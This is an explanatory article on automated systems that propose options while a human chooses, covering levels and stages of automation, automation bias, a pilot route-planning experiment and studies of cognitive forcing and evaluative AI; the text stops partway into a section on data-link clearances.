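# Keeping the decision with a person: automated systems that offer options for a human to choose and carry out

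## What it means to leave the choice to a person

Some automated systems work out what could be done and leave the choice to a person. Suppose two airliners are flying at 35,000 feet on crossing paths. A computer at the air traffic control centre predicts that in eight minutes they will pass three nautical miles apart, where the rules require five. It suggests turning the first aircraft fifteen degrees to the right, climbing the second to 37,000 feet, or slowing one of them down. The controller checks the surrounding traffic, picks the climb and radios the instruction to the pilot. The computer found the problem and the possible remedies, but neither aircraft changed its flight path until the controller made a choice.

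In *decision-stage control*, the machine may gather information and propose actions, but a person selects the action before anything happens. This person is called the *operator* and may be a pilot, controller, soldier, doctor or software developer. The *option set* is the set of actions shown on the screen, which may include every possible action, a short list or only one. If the system marks one option as preferred, that option is its *recommendation*. Designers have used decision-stage control in aviation, air defence and medicine, and more recently in AI agents that write code and ask before they run a command. They usually include a person because a wrong action could kill people or cost a lot of money, and they expect the person to notice when the machine is wrong.

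### The ten levels

The scale that researchers still use to describe such arrangements comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Robots that could do the whole job alone did not yet exist, so the two engineers looked at ways of dividing a decision between an operator and a computer. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was a reply to the many people at the time who thought a system was either automated or not.

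Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the ten levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, using the short form that later writers usually quote. The list below paraphrases them.

| Level | What the computer does | Who selects the action | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Person | Person |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | Person | Person |
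| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Person | Person |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Person | Person |
| 5 | Suggests one option and executes it if the person approves | Person, by approving | Computer |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then executes | Computer, unless the person objects | Computer |
| 7 | Executes, then always informs the person | Computer | Computer |
| 8 | Executes, and informs the person only on request | Computer | Computer |
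| 9 | Executes, and informs the person only if it selects to do so | Computer | Computer |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Computer | Computer |

At levels 2 to 4 the operator both selects the action and carries it out. The levels differ in how far the computer narrows the options before the operator sees them. In the air traffic example, a level 2 system would show every turn, climb, descent and change of speed that keeps the aircraft apart. A level 3 system would show the best three or four, and a level 4 system only the climb. A controller who dislikes the climb can choose something else, but has to think of it without the computer's help.

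The wording of level 4 varies between sources. In the version on PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia of petroleum engineering, the computer suggests several options and proposes one of them. The operator can then compare the recommendation with the other options on the screen, which isn't possible when the computer offers only one suggestion.

At level 5, the machine carries out an action once the person approves it. For example, the controller presses a key and the computer sends the instruction to the aircraft. This still counts as decision-stage control because nothing happens without approval, although the operator now only accepts or rejects the proposal. At level 6, the computer sends the instruction unless the controller objects within, say, thirty seconds. A controller who is busy with another part of the screen may let the time run out without considering the proposal. Level 6 falls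 outside decision-stage control because silence has the same effect as agreement.

Aviation specialists use two terms for the difference between levels 5 and 6. Under *management by consent*, the system may act only after the operator explicitly agrees. Under *management by exception*, the system acts by itself unless the operator steps in. The flight management computers that airlines introduced in the 1980s work mostly by exception, flying an entire programmed route unless the crew changes something. The Airbus A320 was an early example of consent, since it begins its programmed descent from cruising altitude only after the pilot enables it. Consent keeps pilots involved and aware of what the aircraft is about to do, so they can stop a badly timed action. Its known weakness is that a pilot may confirm every prompt out of habit, without considering whether to agree.

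Everyday descriptions of AI systems are seldom this specific. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that companies and regulators use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people without showing what the human can see or change. The phrase fits remote-controlled robots, in which signals travel from sensors to a controller and back to motors, and a person can be part of that circuit. Most decision systems have no such circuit. The label can also have legal consequences. Wilson and colleagues read the European Union's data protection law as giving people a right to an explanation only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, so a nominal human reviewer can put a system beyond that right. The label could apply to a level 2 system, where the person makes the decision, and also to a level 6 system, where the person may not know that a decision was made.

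### The four stages

A decision is only part of the work. Someone or something has to collect the facts beforehand and act on the choice afterwards. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided automation into four stages, which roughly follow the steps by which a person handles information:

1. acquiring information;
2. analysing it;
3. selecting a decision or action;
4. carrying the action out.

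In the air traffic example, radar and flight plans supply the positions of the aircraft (acquisition), and the computer projects their paths forward and finds the conflict (analysis). The controller chooses the climb (selection) and gives the instruction by radio (execution). Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Here, the computer automates acquisition and analysis almost completely, helps with selection by offering options, and leaves execution to the controller.

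In decision-stage control, the person keeps one of the four stages, selection. The machine may do as much of the acquisition and analysis as the designer likes, and execution either stays with the person (levels 2 to 4) or passes to the machine after the person approves (level 5). Much of what the operator knows therefore comes from the machine. A controller can choose freely among five remedies and still choose badly because the radar has lost track of a third aircraft.

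### Why the machine should stop at a suggestion

Parasuraman and colleagues also argue in their 2000 paper that a designer should pick a tentative level of automation for a function and examine how it affects the human operator. The designer should then consider how reliable the automation is and what consequences its errors would have, and revise the level if necessary.

The effect on the operator comes first because automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. It can lighten a heavy workload, which is often why it is installed. But automating decisions tends to reduce *situation awareness*, the operator's current understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. People are less aware of changes that another agent makes than of changes they make themselves. For example, if a computer resolves every conflict between aircraft on its own, the controller no longer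 has to work out each remedy and so has no particular reason to look at the aircraft involved.

Automated decisions also encourage *complacency*, which means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. The danger is greatest with automation that is very reliable but not perfect, and with operators who have several other things to do, as pilots and controllers normally have. People who stop making a certain kind of decision also gradually get worse at it. When the automation fails, the person who has to take over has lost track of the situation, was probably not watching, and is out of practice.

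The next consideration is *reliability*, the share of cases in which the system's advice is right. Operators lose trust in an unreliable system and may stop using it even for the tasks it does well. A reliable system avoids that problem but makes complacency more likely. The right level of automation therefore also depends on the last consideration, the cost of a wrong decision. Parasuraman and colleagues treat risk as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability, so a rare error can still carry a high risk if its consequences are bad enough.

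They conclude that in risky situations the system may suggest an action but should not execute it, which limits it to level 4 on the scale. Level 5 exceeds that limit, although the person still decides. For air traffic control, one of their main examples, they favour heavy automation of the first two stages, but in the third they would let the computer do no more than suggest a preferred solution to the controller. If a designer automates the selection more fully, they would still leave the physical act to the person as a last chance to review the choice.

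They allow two exceptions. The machine can make low-risk decisions, partly because a complex system produces so many of them that an operator who approved each one would have no attention left for the important ones. It can also make high-risk decisions when a human has no time to respond. For example, when instruments detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, control rods drop into the core automatically because an operator might not act soon enough.

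Parasuraman and colleagues also reject the argument that if engineers can make the gathering and analysis of information extremely reliable, they can do the same for decisions, leaving the person with nothing to add. Engineers achieve high reliability for the conditions they know about, they argue, but real operations include equipment faults, erratic behaviour by other people and machines, and futures that nobody can predict exactly. The automated decision will therefore be wrong in some conditions. If a person then has to rescue the situation, the lost awareness and skill may make the rescue late or impossible. NASA similarly teaches engineers that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

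This is a good argument against a designer who wants full automation but expects a human to take over when it fails. It is weaker against one who plans for no human takeover. It also does not show that level 4 is safe, because an operator who accepts every suggestion without checking it will lose awareness and practice there too, and the errors will still have real effects.

### When the person improves the result

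Limiting automation to suggestions helps only if the operator has the time, attention and knowledge to judge the options. The automation must also be right often enough to be useful, and transparent enough for the operator to see when it is wrong.

Operators can rely on a system's advice too much or too little. *Automation bias* is following the advice instead of examining the evidence, which leads the operator to repeat the system's errors. Complacency, or checking the system too little, has much the same result. *Disuse* is rejecting or ignoring good advice. Fixing one problem can cause the other. For example, warnings that make operators suspicious of bad advice may make them suspicious of good advice too.

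A little arithmetic shows how these failures weigh against each other. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Let *r* be the probability that the advice is right, *c* the probability that the operator corrects it when it is wrong, and *f* the probability that the operator drops it when it is right and does something wrong instead. The final action is right in two kinds of case: the advice was right and the operator kept it, or the advice was wrong and the operator corrected it. So

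accuracy = *r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*c*.

If the machine simply executed its own advice, its accuracy would be *r*. Subtracting *r* from the expression above leaves (1 − *r*)*c* − *rf*. The operator therefore improves on automatic execution only if

(1 − *r*)*c* > *rf*,

or, in words, only if the operator repairs more wrong advice than the operator spoils right advice.

Suppose an operator corrects 30% of the wrong proposals (*c* = 0.3) and discards 2% of the right ones (*f* = 0.02). If the advice is right 90% of the time, the operator raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.882 + 0.030 = 0.912. In a thousand cases, the operator corrects 30 of the 100 wrong proposals and discards 18 of the 900 right ones. If the advice is right 99% of the time, the same operator lowers accuracy from 0.99 to 0.9702 + 0.003, or about 0.973. The operator is just as careful as before, but now corrects only three of the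 ten wrong proposals in a thousand and discards about 20 of the 990 right ones.

The break-even point for this operator is *r* = *c*/(*c* + *f*) = 0.3/0.32, or about 94%. At 99% reliability, even an operator who caught every error would lower accuracy from 99% to about 98.0% by dropping 2% of the good advice. With *c* = 0.3, the operator would improve accuracy at that level only by dropping fewer than about 1 in 330 pieces of good advice.

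So far the calculation has counted every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true. Let *W* be the cost of carrying out wrong advice and *D* the cost of dropping right advice. The operator is then worth having if

(1 − *r*)*cW* > *rfD*.

With the 99% system, the condition holds once *W* is more than 6.6 times *D*. In the air traffic example it probably is, so the controller makes the system safer even while lowering the share of correct decisions. Turning down a good remedy and picking a poorer one will usually delay a flight by a few minutes and use some extra fuel, whereas a bad remedy might cause two aircraft to collide.

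The case for leaving the choice to an operator is also weaker when rejecting right advice is much worse than following wrong advice. If a pilot ignores a correct cockpit warning to climb away from a mountain, the aircraft may be destroyed, while obeying a false warning leads to a frightening minute. If rejecting right advice does ten times as much harm as following wrong advice, the operator in the example does harm even at 90% reliability. This is a reason to train pilots to obey such warnings at once, or to let the machine act.

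Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, developed a fuller criterion of this sort for detecting failures. A designer enters the probabilities of missed failures and false alarms for the human and for the automation, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. The better choice is whichever has the higher expected value. The same logic of weighting errors by their consequences applies to decision-stage control, although there the human and the machine act in sequence, whereas Sheridan and Parasuraman compared them as alternatives.

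The simple formula treats *r*, *c* and *f* as independent, but complacency gives good reason to think that they are not. As a system improves, its users meet fewer errors and check less, so *c* probably falls while *r* rises. Experimenters have given operators wrong advice in a simulated command post partly to measure this. The formula also assumes that rejecting right advice leads to a wrong action, but planning tasks often have several acceptable answers, and an operator who chooses the second-best route does little damage. Finally, the formula ignores how long a check takes. Even a perfect check is useless if it takes ten minutes and the controller has only eight.

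If the controller in the example would choose correctly 93% of the time without advice, using the 90% system lowers the result to 91.2%. *Complementarity*, in which person and machine together do better than either does alone, is hard to achieve. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two where the AI outperformed the people, and did better where it did not. This is roughly what the arithmetic would lead one to expect, since a person who reviews a superior machine has few errors to find and many correct answers to overturn.

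### Checking a computer that decides better

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to think that *c*, which the arithmetic treated simply as a number, may be close to zero exactly where the machine is most useful. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, where computers ran the equipment and operators watched. She observed that if the rules for a decision can be written down in full, a computer can apply them faster than a person, with more factors and more exact criteria. The operator then can't check in real time that the computer is following the rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that same judgement is a poor test of what is acceptable.

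She also noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Manual skills fade without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose an unusual fault. She suspected that operators in her day were relying on skills they had gained before the automation arrived, which their successors would never acquire. A person who takes over in a hurry also lacks the up-to-date understanding of the process that an operator builds up while working. Manual operators used to come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get it.

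Most of this concerns monitoring, and an operator who must choose every time has more to do than one who only watches. But Bainbridge also considered advice, and was not much more hopeful about it. People who follow advice react more slowly than when they work out the actions themselves, their actions fit together less well, and they get no practice in thinking. She reported a study by Ephrath in which computer help made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. She also saw no point in having a computer give instructions to a person who only passes them on to the equipment, since a more reliable device could do that.

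The objection is strongest where the computer does better because it is faster or takes more into account, and weaker where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A controller might need minutes to find a remedy that suits six aircraft at once, but only seconds to see that a proposed climb leads into the path of a seventh. Bainbridge herself thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. She advised that if an operator must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even when a more efficient method exists. In the formula's terms, a designer who takes this advice gives up some *r* to gain some *c*. Whether that is worthwhile depends again on how serious the errors would be.

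### Objections to the ladder

The ten levels are convenient, but many specialists consider them too simple. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that the short list usually quoted omits much of the 1978 original. The original was a three-page table with one column for what the human does, another for what the computer does, and arrows between them showing which step depended on which. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later authors applied the levels to entire aircraft and teams, where dozens of decisions go on at once.

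Johnson and colleagues' most relevant criticism for option sets is that the levels are not really ordered from less machine power to more. If the computer filters the options and the operator has no other way of knowing what was possible, it is far from clear who holds the power, even though supplying options seems a lesser task than selecting one. A level 3 system that leaves out the best remedy has made part of the decision, and the controller who picks from the remaining three will not know. In some respects, a level 4 system that suggests one remedy and lets the controller inspect all the others leaves the controller freer.

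They also object that the levels treat different kinds of activity, such as getting options, approving an action and reporting on it, as amounts of one thing. In their alternative, the designer lists what each party needs from the other at every step. A person may need a ranking of the options and the factors behind it to select well, and the computer's reasoning and level of confidence to approve well. Two systems can both be at level 5 even if one supplies all of this information and the other supplies none.

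In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects to placing systems on a single line from manual to automatic, because it implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. He admits that his own textbook used to present it that way. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and would aim for high levels of both in most difficult tasks. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with little human control because there is no time for a person to intervene.

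Two axes are better than one, although the four stages already allowed for much of what Shneiderman wants. A system that analyses traffic automatically but leaves the choice to the controller has high automation at one stage and high human control at another. Shneiderman grants that the stages refine the levels but thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal. That is hard to reconcile with the 2000 paper's recommendation that designers go no higher than level 4 when the stakes are high.

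Researchers also disagree about whether the levels predict anything. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning examined Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which had found regular effects of the degree of automation on performance and awareness. Only four of the 18 used participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. As automation increased, routine performance on the main task improved in one of the five experiments, got worse in another and showed no relation in the other three. Five studies are too few to prove that the levels are useless in real work, but they give designers little basis for predicting the effect of moving from level 3 to level 5.

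The scale's originators have answered some of this criticism. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says that the 1978 report was never meant to provide design guidance, and Sheridan had earlier said he was surprised by how seriously people took the levels. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the stages and levels as the basis of a model of trade-offs, which he thinks researchers can simplify in some places and elaborate in others to make it more useful in design. The scale survives most of the criticism as a description of who selects and who executes a single action, but it does not measure whether the person can choose well.

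Some practitioners have found fixed levels of automation to be of limited use. Jamieson and Skraaning recount a 2014 petroleum engineering workshop at which a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes. They also quote a working group of the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had begun by defining fixed levels of automation for their crews. But pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer on and off separately, in combinations that don't fit a single scale. The airlines later rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

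## Pilots and dispatchers choosing a new route

Airliners rarely follow their original flight plan exactly. Storms develop, winds shift, airports close and passengers fall ill. The pilots then agree on a new route with air traffic controllers and the airline's *dispatchers*, who plan and follow flights from the ground. A computer can search far more routes than a person can, but its model of the weather may leave out something an experienced pilot knows. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested whether pilots who keep the final choice still use that knowledge once the computer has proposed a route.

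### The experiment with thirty pilots

Thirty pilots from eight major airlines volunteered, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about three hours on the study, half of it learning to use a simulated planning tool called the Flight-Planning Test Bed. One of its two screens showed a map with the aircraft, its possible routes, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other listed the altitude, turbulence, fuel and timing for each leg of a route. Pilots could compare up to four routes on display.

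The researchers divided the pilots into three groups of ten and gave each group a different version of the tool:

- In the *sketching version*, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The computer worked out the best altitudes, the fuel remaining and the arrival time.
- In the *constraint version*, the pilot could also set the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
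- The *automatic version* had both of these tools. In addition, the computer displayed a route of its own as soon as it found a problem with the original one, using limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud, and could choose any route they liked.

The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed so that the computer would propose a risky route under its strictest limits. Scattered thunderstorms lay along the way, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The computer proposed an eastern route between two severe storms because it treated the forecast, which showed a gap there, as certain. But summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have merged. If the pilot accepted light turbulence and precipitation, the computer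 offered a better route to the west.

The table gives the main results for the first three cases, as numbers of pilots out of ten.

| Version | Case 1: worked out routes both north and south of the storm | Case 2: missed the faster northern route | Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | Case 3: chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Constraint | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
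| Automatic | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same study, states that in the third case one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The counts were four pilots and one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about three times in ten, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The automatic and constraint versions differed by one pilot, so the experiment gives little reason to think that an unrequested proposal does more harm than one the pilot asks for.

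The first case is better evidence that the computer's proposals change pilots' choices. On a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, all thirty pilots went north around a line of storms. Eighteen of the twenty who could get a route from the computer took the one it proposed, which passed fairly close to the storms. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, two chose that route and six stayed farther north. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 250 experiments. Both routes were reasonable, so accepting the computer's was not a mistake.

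In the second case, from Oakland to Joliet in Illinois, the proposal helped. The storm looked smaller to the south, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern one had tailwinds. Four sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind display. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north. Sketching also led one pilot in the third case to fly east around the entire storm system, which used 24% more fuel than the western route.

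The automatic version saved some pilots eight minutes in one case and may have led others between two thunderstorms in another. The second effect matters far more if errors are judged by how serious their consequences are.

### How an early proposal changes the choice

The pilots' comments suggest why the proposals mattered. In the first case, pilots who sketched a route had to choose each leg in turn. At one navigation point they had to decide whether to keep going east or turn south towards the destination. When they zoomed in to find the next point, they saw that the southern leg passed close to the forecast storm. Several then wondered what would happen if the storm moved farther north than predicted.

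Most pilots with a computer-made route never faced that decision. They saw on the national map that the route cleared the storm, checked the fuel and arrival time, and accepted it. All ten sketching pilots displayed the network of airways they could use to build a route, but only five of the ten with the automatic version did. Both groups had access to the same data, but drawing a route led the sketching pilots to look at the information that mattered.

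In the third case, pilots with the automatic version did look for alternatives. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them produced the western route, opened the turbulence display and saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. So they rejected it and went back to the computer's eastern route, without considering how the storms beside that route might develop. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

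Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. These pilots kept the final choice and compared at least two routes, but they judged the alternative by one criterion and treated the proposed route as the default if the alternative failed. They had full authority over the decision but did not make it independently of the proposal.

Ordinary planning habits were partly to blame. One sketching pilot reached the eastern gap without being given a proposal. At each navigation point he chose the next leg that took him away from the nearest storm, and he never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

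The researchers then repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith et al. (1997) concluded from both groups that a proposal shown early in a person's thinking affects how they assess the situation and rate the alternatives. They found that an early proposal can strongly push its user towards a poor decision when the computer's model is incomplete. The finding still matters in practice because some dispatchers now use AI software that searches weather and congestion data for routes, as Kwon reports in *Aerospace America*.

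### Saved effort or reasonable trust

A simpler explanation is that people accept a proposal to save work. This fits the first case, where only one in ten pilots with either computer-aided version worked out more than one specific route, compared with six in ten of those who sketched. It fits the third case badly, because the pilots with the automatic version explored the most and still chose the poor route most often. They may have saved effort by checking routes against one measure instead of thinking again about the weather.

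The pilots may also have trusted the computer for good reason. Everyone met the cases in the same order, so pilots with the automatic version saw two sound proposals before the bad one. In the second case, the computer did better than four of the ten pilots who planned for themselves. The experiment cannot rule this explanation out. But the pilots knew that thunderstorm forecasts can be wrong, and the computer's good record on fuel and distance was no reason to stop considering that. A cleaner test would show the same poor route to some pilots at the start and to others only after they had made a choice.

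Later work has measured how far advice moves an expert. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared the estimates that pathology experts made alone with those they made with AI advice. A common measure for this purpose is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate).

The weight an expert gives the advice ranges from 0, for ignoring it, to 1, for adopting it completely. If an expert's own estimate is 40%, the AI's is 60% and the final answer is 50%, the weight is 0.5. The average in the study was 0.51, and the advice influenced experts more when they were short of time.

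Moving halfway can be reasonable. If two advisers are equally accurate and make different errors, the average of their estimates is usually better than either one. Even the effect of time pressure could be sensible, because a hurried expert has reason to doubt their own estimate. The danger is giving the advice the same weight when the expert has information that the machine lacks, as the pilots did in the third case.

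### Choosing first and hearing criticism afterwards

If an early proposal distorts the decision, one remedy is to delay the proposal. In a *critiquing system*, the operator chooses first and the computer then looks for faults in that choice. A pilot would draw a route without help, and the computer would point out that it runs into a headwind or passes too close to a storm. By then the pilot has examined the weather and has their own plan to compare with the criticism.

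This would probably have helped in the second case, where a headwind warning would have shown the southbound pilots what they had missed. The third case is harder, because a critic that used the same strict limits and treated the forecast as certain would flag turbulence on the western route and nothing on the eastern one. A pilot who had chosen well would then have to defend the choice against a mistaken objection. Delaying the computer's contribution does not remove its errors, but it gives the operator a better chance of noticing them.

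Professionals may also discount advice that comes after they have decided. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people either decided first or saw the AI's answer first. Deciding first, a remedy for automation bias, reduced the number of wrong recommendations that people followed. But radiologists who decided first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

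Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested the timing of AI help in real clinical work. Eight sleep professionals marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings, with AI help either from the start or only afterwards, as a check on their own marks. The later check gave more accurate counts of awakenings. When the AI also explained its marks during this check, the median improvement in finding individual awakenings was about 30% greater than without explanations. However, help from the start was faster, and most participants preferred it. The sample was small, and the researchers measured accuracy against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who follows the AI's advice.

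### Making people think before they accept

Asking the user for a decision first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that interrupts quick judgements to make the user think about the evidence. Doctors used it before AI researchers did, in checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several versions in an online experiment with 199 people.

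Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the simple designs, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation, and one version also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait thirty seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Another group worked without AI.

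When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people using the simple designs followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those using the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient despite the bad advice from 8% to 27%. Both groups still did worse than people with no AI, who found it 49% of the time on the same questions. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, which suggests that deciding first has no advantage over a pause or a button.

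Forcing did not improve the results overall. Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with the simple designs and 42% without AI. These rates imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with the simple designs and 67% with forcing. Forcing helped people resist bad advice, but it also led them to reject good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%, more than any group.

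Participants also liked the forcing designs less and rated them as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for the simple ones. When the suggestions were wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. Forcing clearly helped people who enjoy mental effort to overcome bad advice and get both ingredients right, but the gain among other people was too small to distinguish from chance.

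Newer AI systems often present a plan of several steps instead of a single answer, which gives the user more to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two kinds of question about such plans with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing. One asked users to identify the plan's assumptions, and the other asked what would happen if an important step changed. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Asking both questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Users found the question about changing a step more helpful, however, so a company that chose its safeguards by customer ratings could pick the less effective one.

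### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical answer is to leave out the recommendation, so that the pilot has no default to fall back on. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed this approach and called it *evaluative AI*. The computer may filter out unlikely options, but the user decides which of the remaining ones to investigate, and the computer supplies evidence for and against each. In the flight-planning task, a pilot interested in the western route would see that it avoids the worst storms but has turbulence near the end. For the eastern route, the computer would show clear air in the forecast but two severe storms beside the path.

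Le and colleagues tested the idea by asking 302 people to judge whether the price of each of twelve houses was low, medium or high. One group saw a model's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. People who saw no recommendation gave the model's answer in 53% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 74% for the group that saw one. They also departed from the model's answer more often when it was right, in 24% of cases compared with 18%. The extra evidence did not measurably slow people down, as both groups took about eighteen minutes to finish the task.

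The researchers deliberately chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which made resisting its advice more useful than it would usually be. Removing the recommendation prevented about 21 errors for every hundred wrong predictions and added about 7 for every hundred right ones. At these rates, even if everyone who avoided the model's wrong answer had found the right one, removing the recommendation would not have reduced errors overall with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time. Evidence can also mislead people, as a recommendation can. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price and all the participants chose that, but the true price was high.

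The advantage disappeared in a test with a better model. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that a person earned more than the median income. The model was right in 15 of the 20 examples. Kornowicz scored each answer by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People with evaluative AI averaged 0.230, those with only a recommendation 0.173, and those without AI 0.200. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI made people's estimates worse, but it gives no sign of an improvement.

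Decisions also took longer with evaluative AI here, about 52 seconds each compared with 41 with a recommendation alone. Participants had to press buttons to see the evidence, and only 63% opened it in every round. In Le's experiment the evidence was part of the display, which may partly explain the different result. Leaving out the recommendation did not lead people to examine the case more closely. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI named about three of the person's characteristics on average, while those with evaluative AI named fewer than two.

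Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect that average accuracy might hide. They gave 290 people sets of sixteen words and asked whether a particular theme was present, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs of the AI's help. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation.

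The difference lay in how much evidence people wanted before they said yes. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion from signal detection theory:

criterion = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Here *H* is the share of real themes a person detects, *F* is the share of false themes the person accepts, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A positive criterion means the person leans towards saying no. A plain recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When people saw evidence without a recommendation, their criterion was about the same as that of people with no AI. Participants who knew more about this kind of task were no less affected, though all participants were members of the public, not professionals.

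Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but that name is debatable, because people started out leaning heavily towards saying no (a criterion of about 1.16) and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. However, they modelled the task on a forensic analyst searching files for a suspect. An analyst with a lower threshold would identify more guilty people but also accuse more innocent ones. A police force that wanted to avoid false accusations might well accept twenty extra seconds per decision to keep the threshold high.

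## Controllers and pilots asked to accept a computer's proposal

A pilot who plans a route around a storm can compare several alternatives. For other decisions in air traffic, a screen shows a single instruction or remedy, and a pilot or controller has to accept or reject it. Most of the evidence on people mistakenly accepting bad proposals comes from pilots, and most of the evidence on people mistakenly rejecting good ones comes from controllers.

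### What pilots want

In 1998 Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter published a survey of 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preferences shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was of little importance.

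Moving from management by consent to management by exception is easy to justify for unimportant tasks, but harder to justify when the pilot is under time pressure or has a heavy workload. A busy pilot has less time to consider a request for consent, but also less time to notice that the computer has begun to do something wrong, and so may discover the mistake late.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that 78.2% of the pilots surveyed had been surprised by automation at some point. Many also complained that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. More than 75% of the reported problems with overriding concerned reprogramming the computer, and the rest concerned taking manual control. A pilot who refuses a proposal therefore still has to tell the computer what to do instead.

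### Consenting to a clearance sent by data link

Pilots who prefer to be asked for consent do not necessarily use it well. Olson and Sarter tested this with *clearances*, which are controllers' instructions permitting an aircraft to fly a certain route, altitude or speed. Controllers traditionally give them by radio. A *data link* sends the clearance to the cockpit as a digital message, and some systems can load it directly into the flight management computer and the autopilot's control panel once the pilot accepts it.

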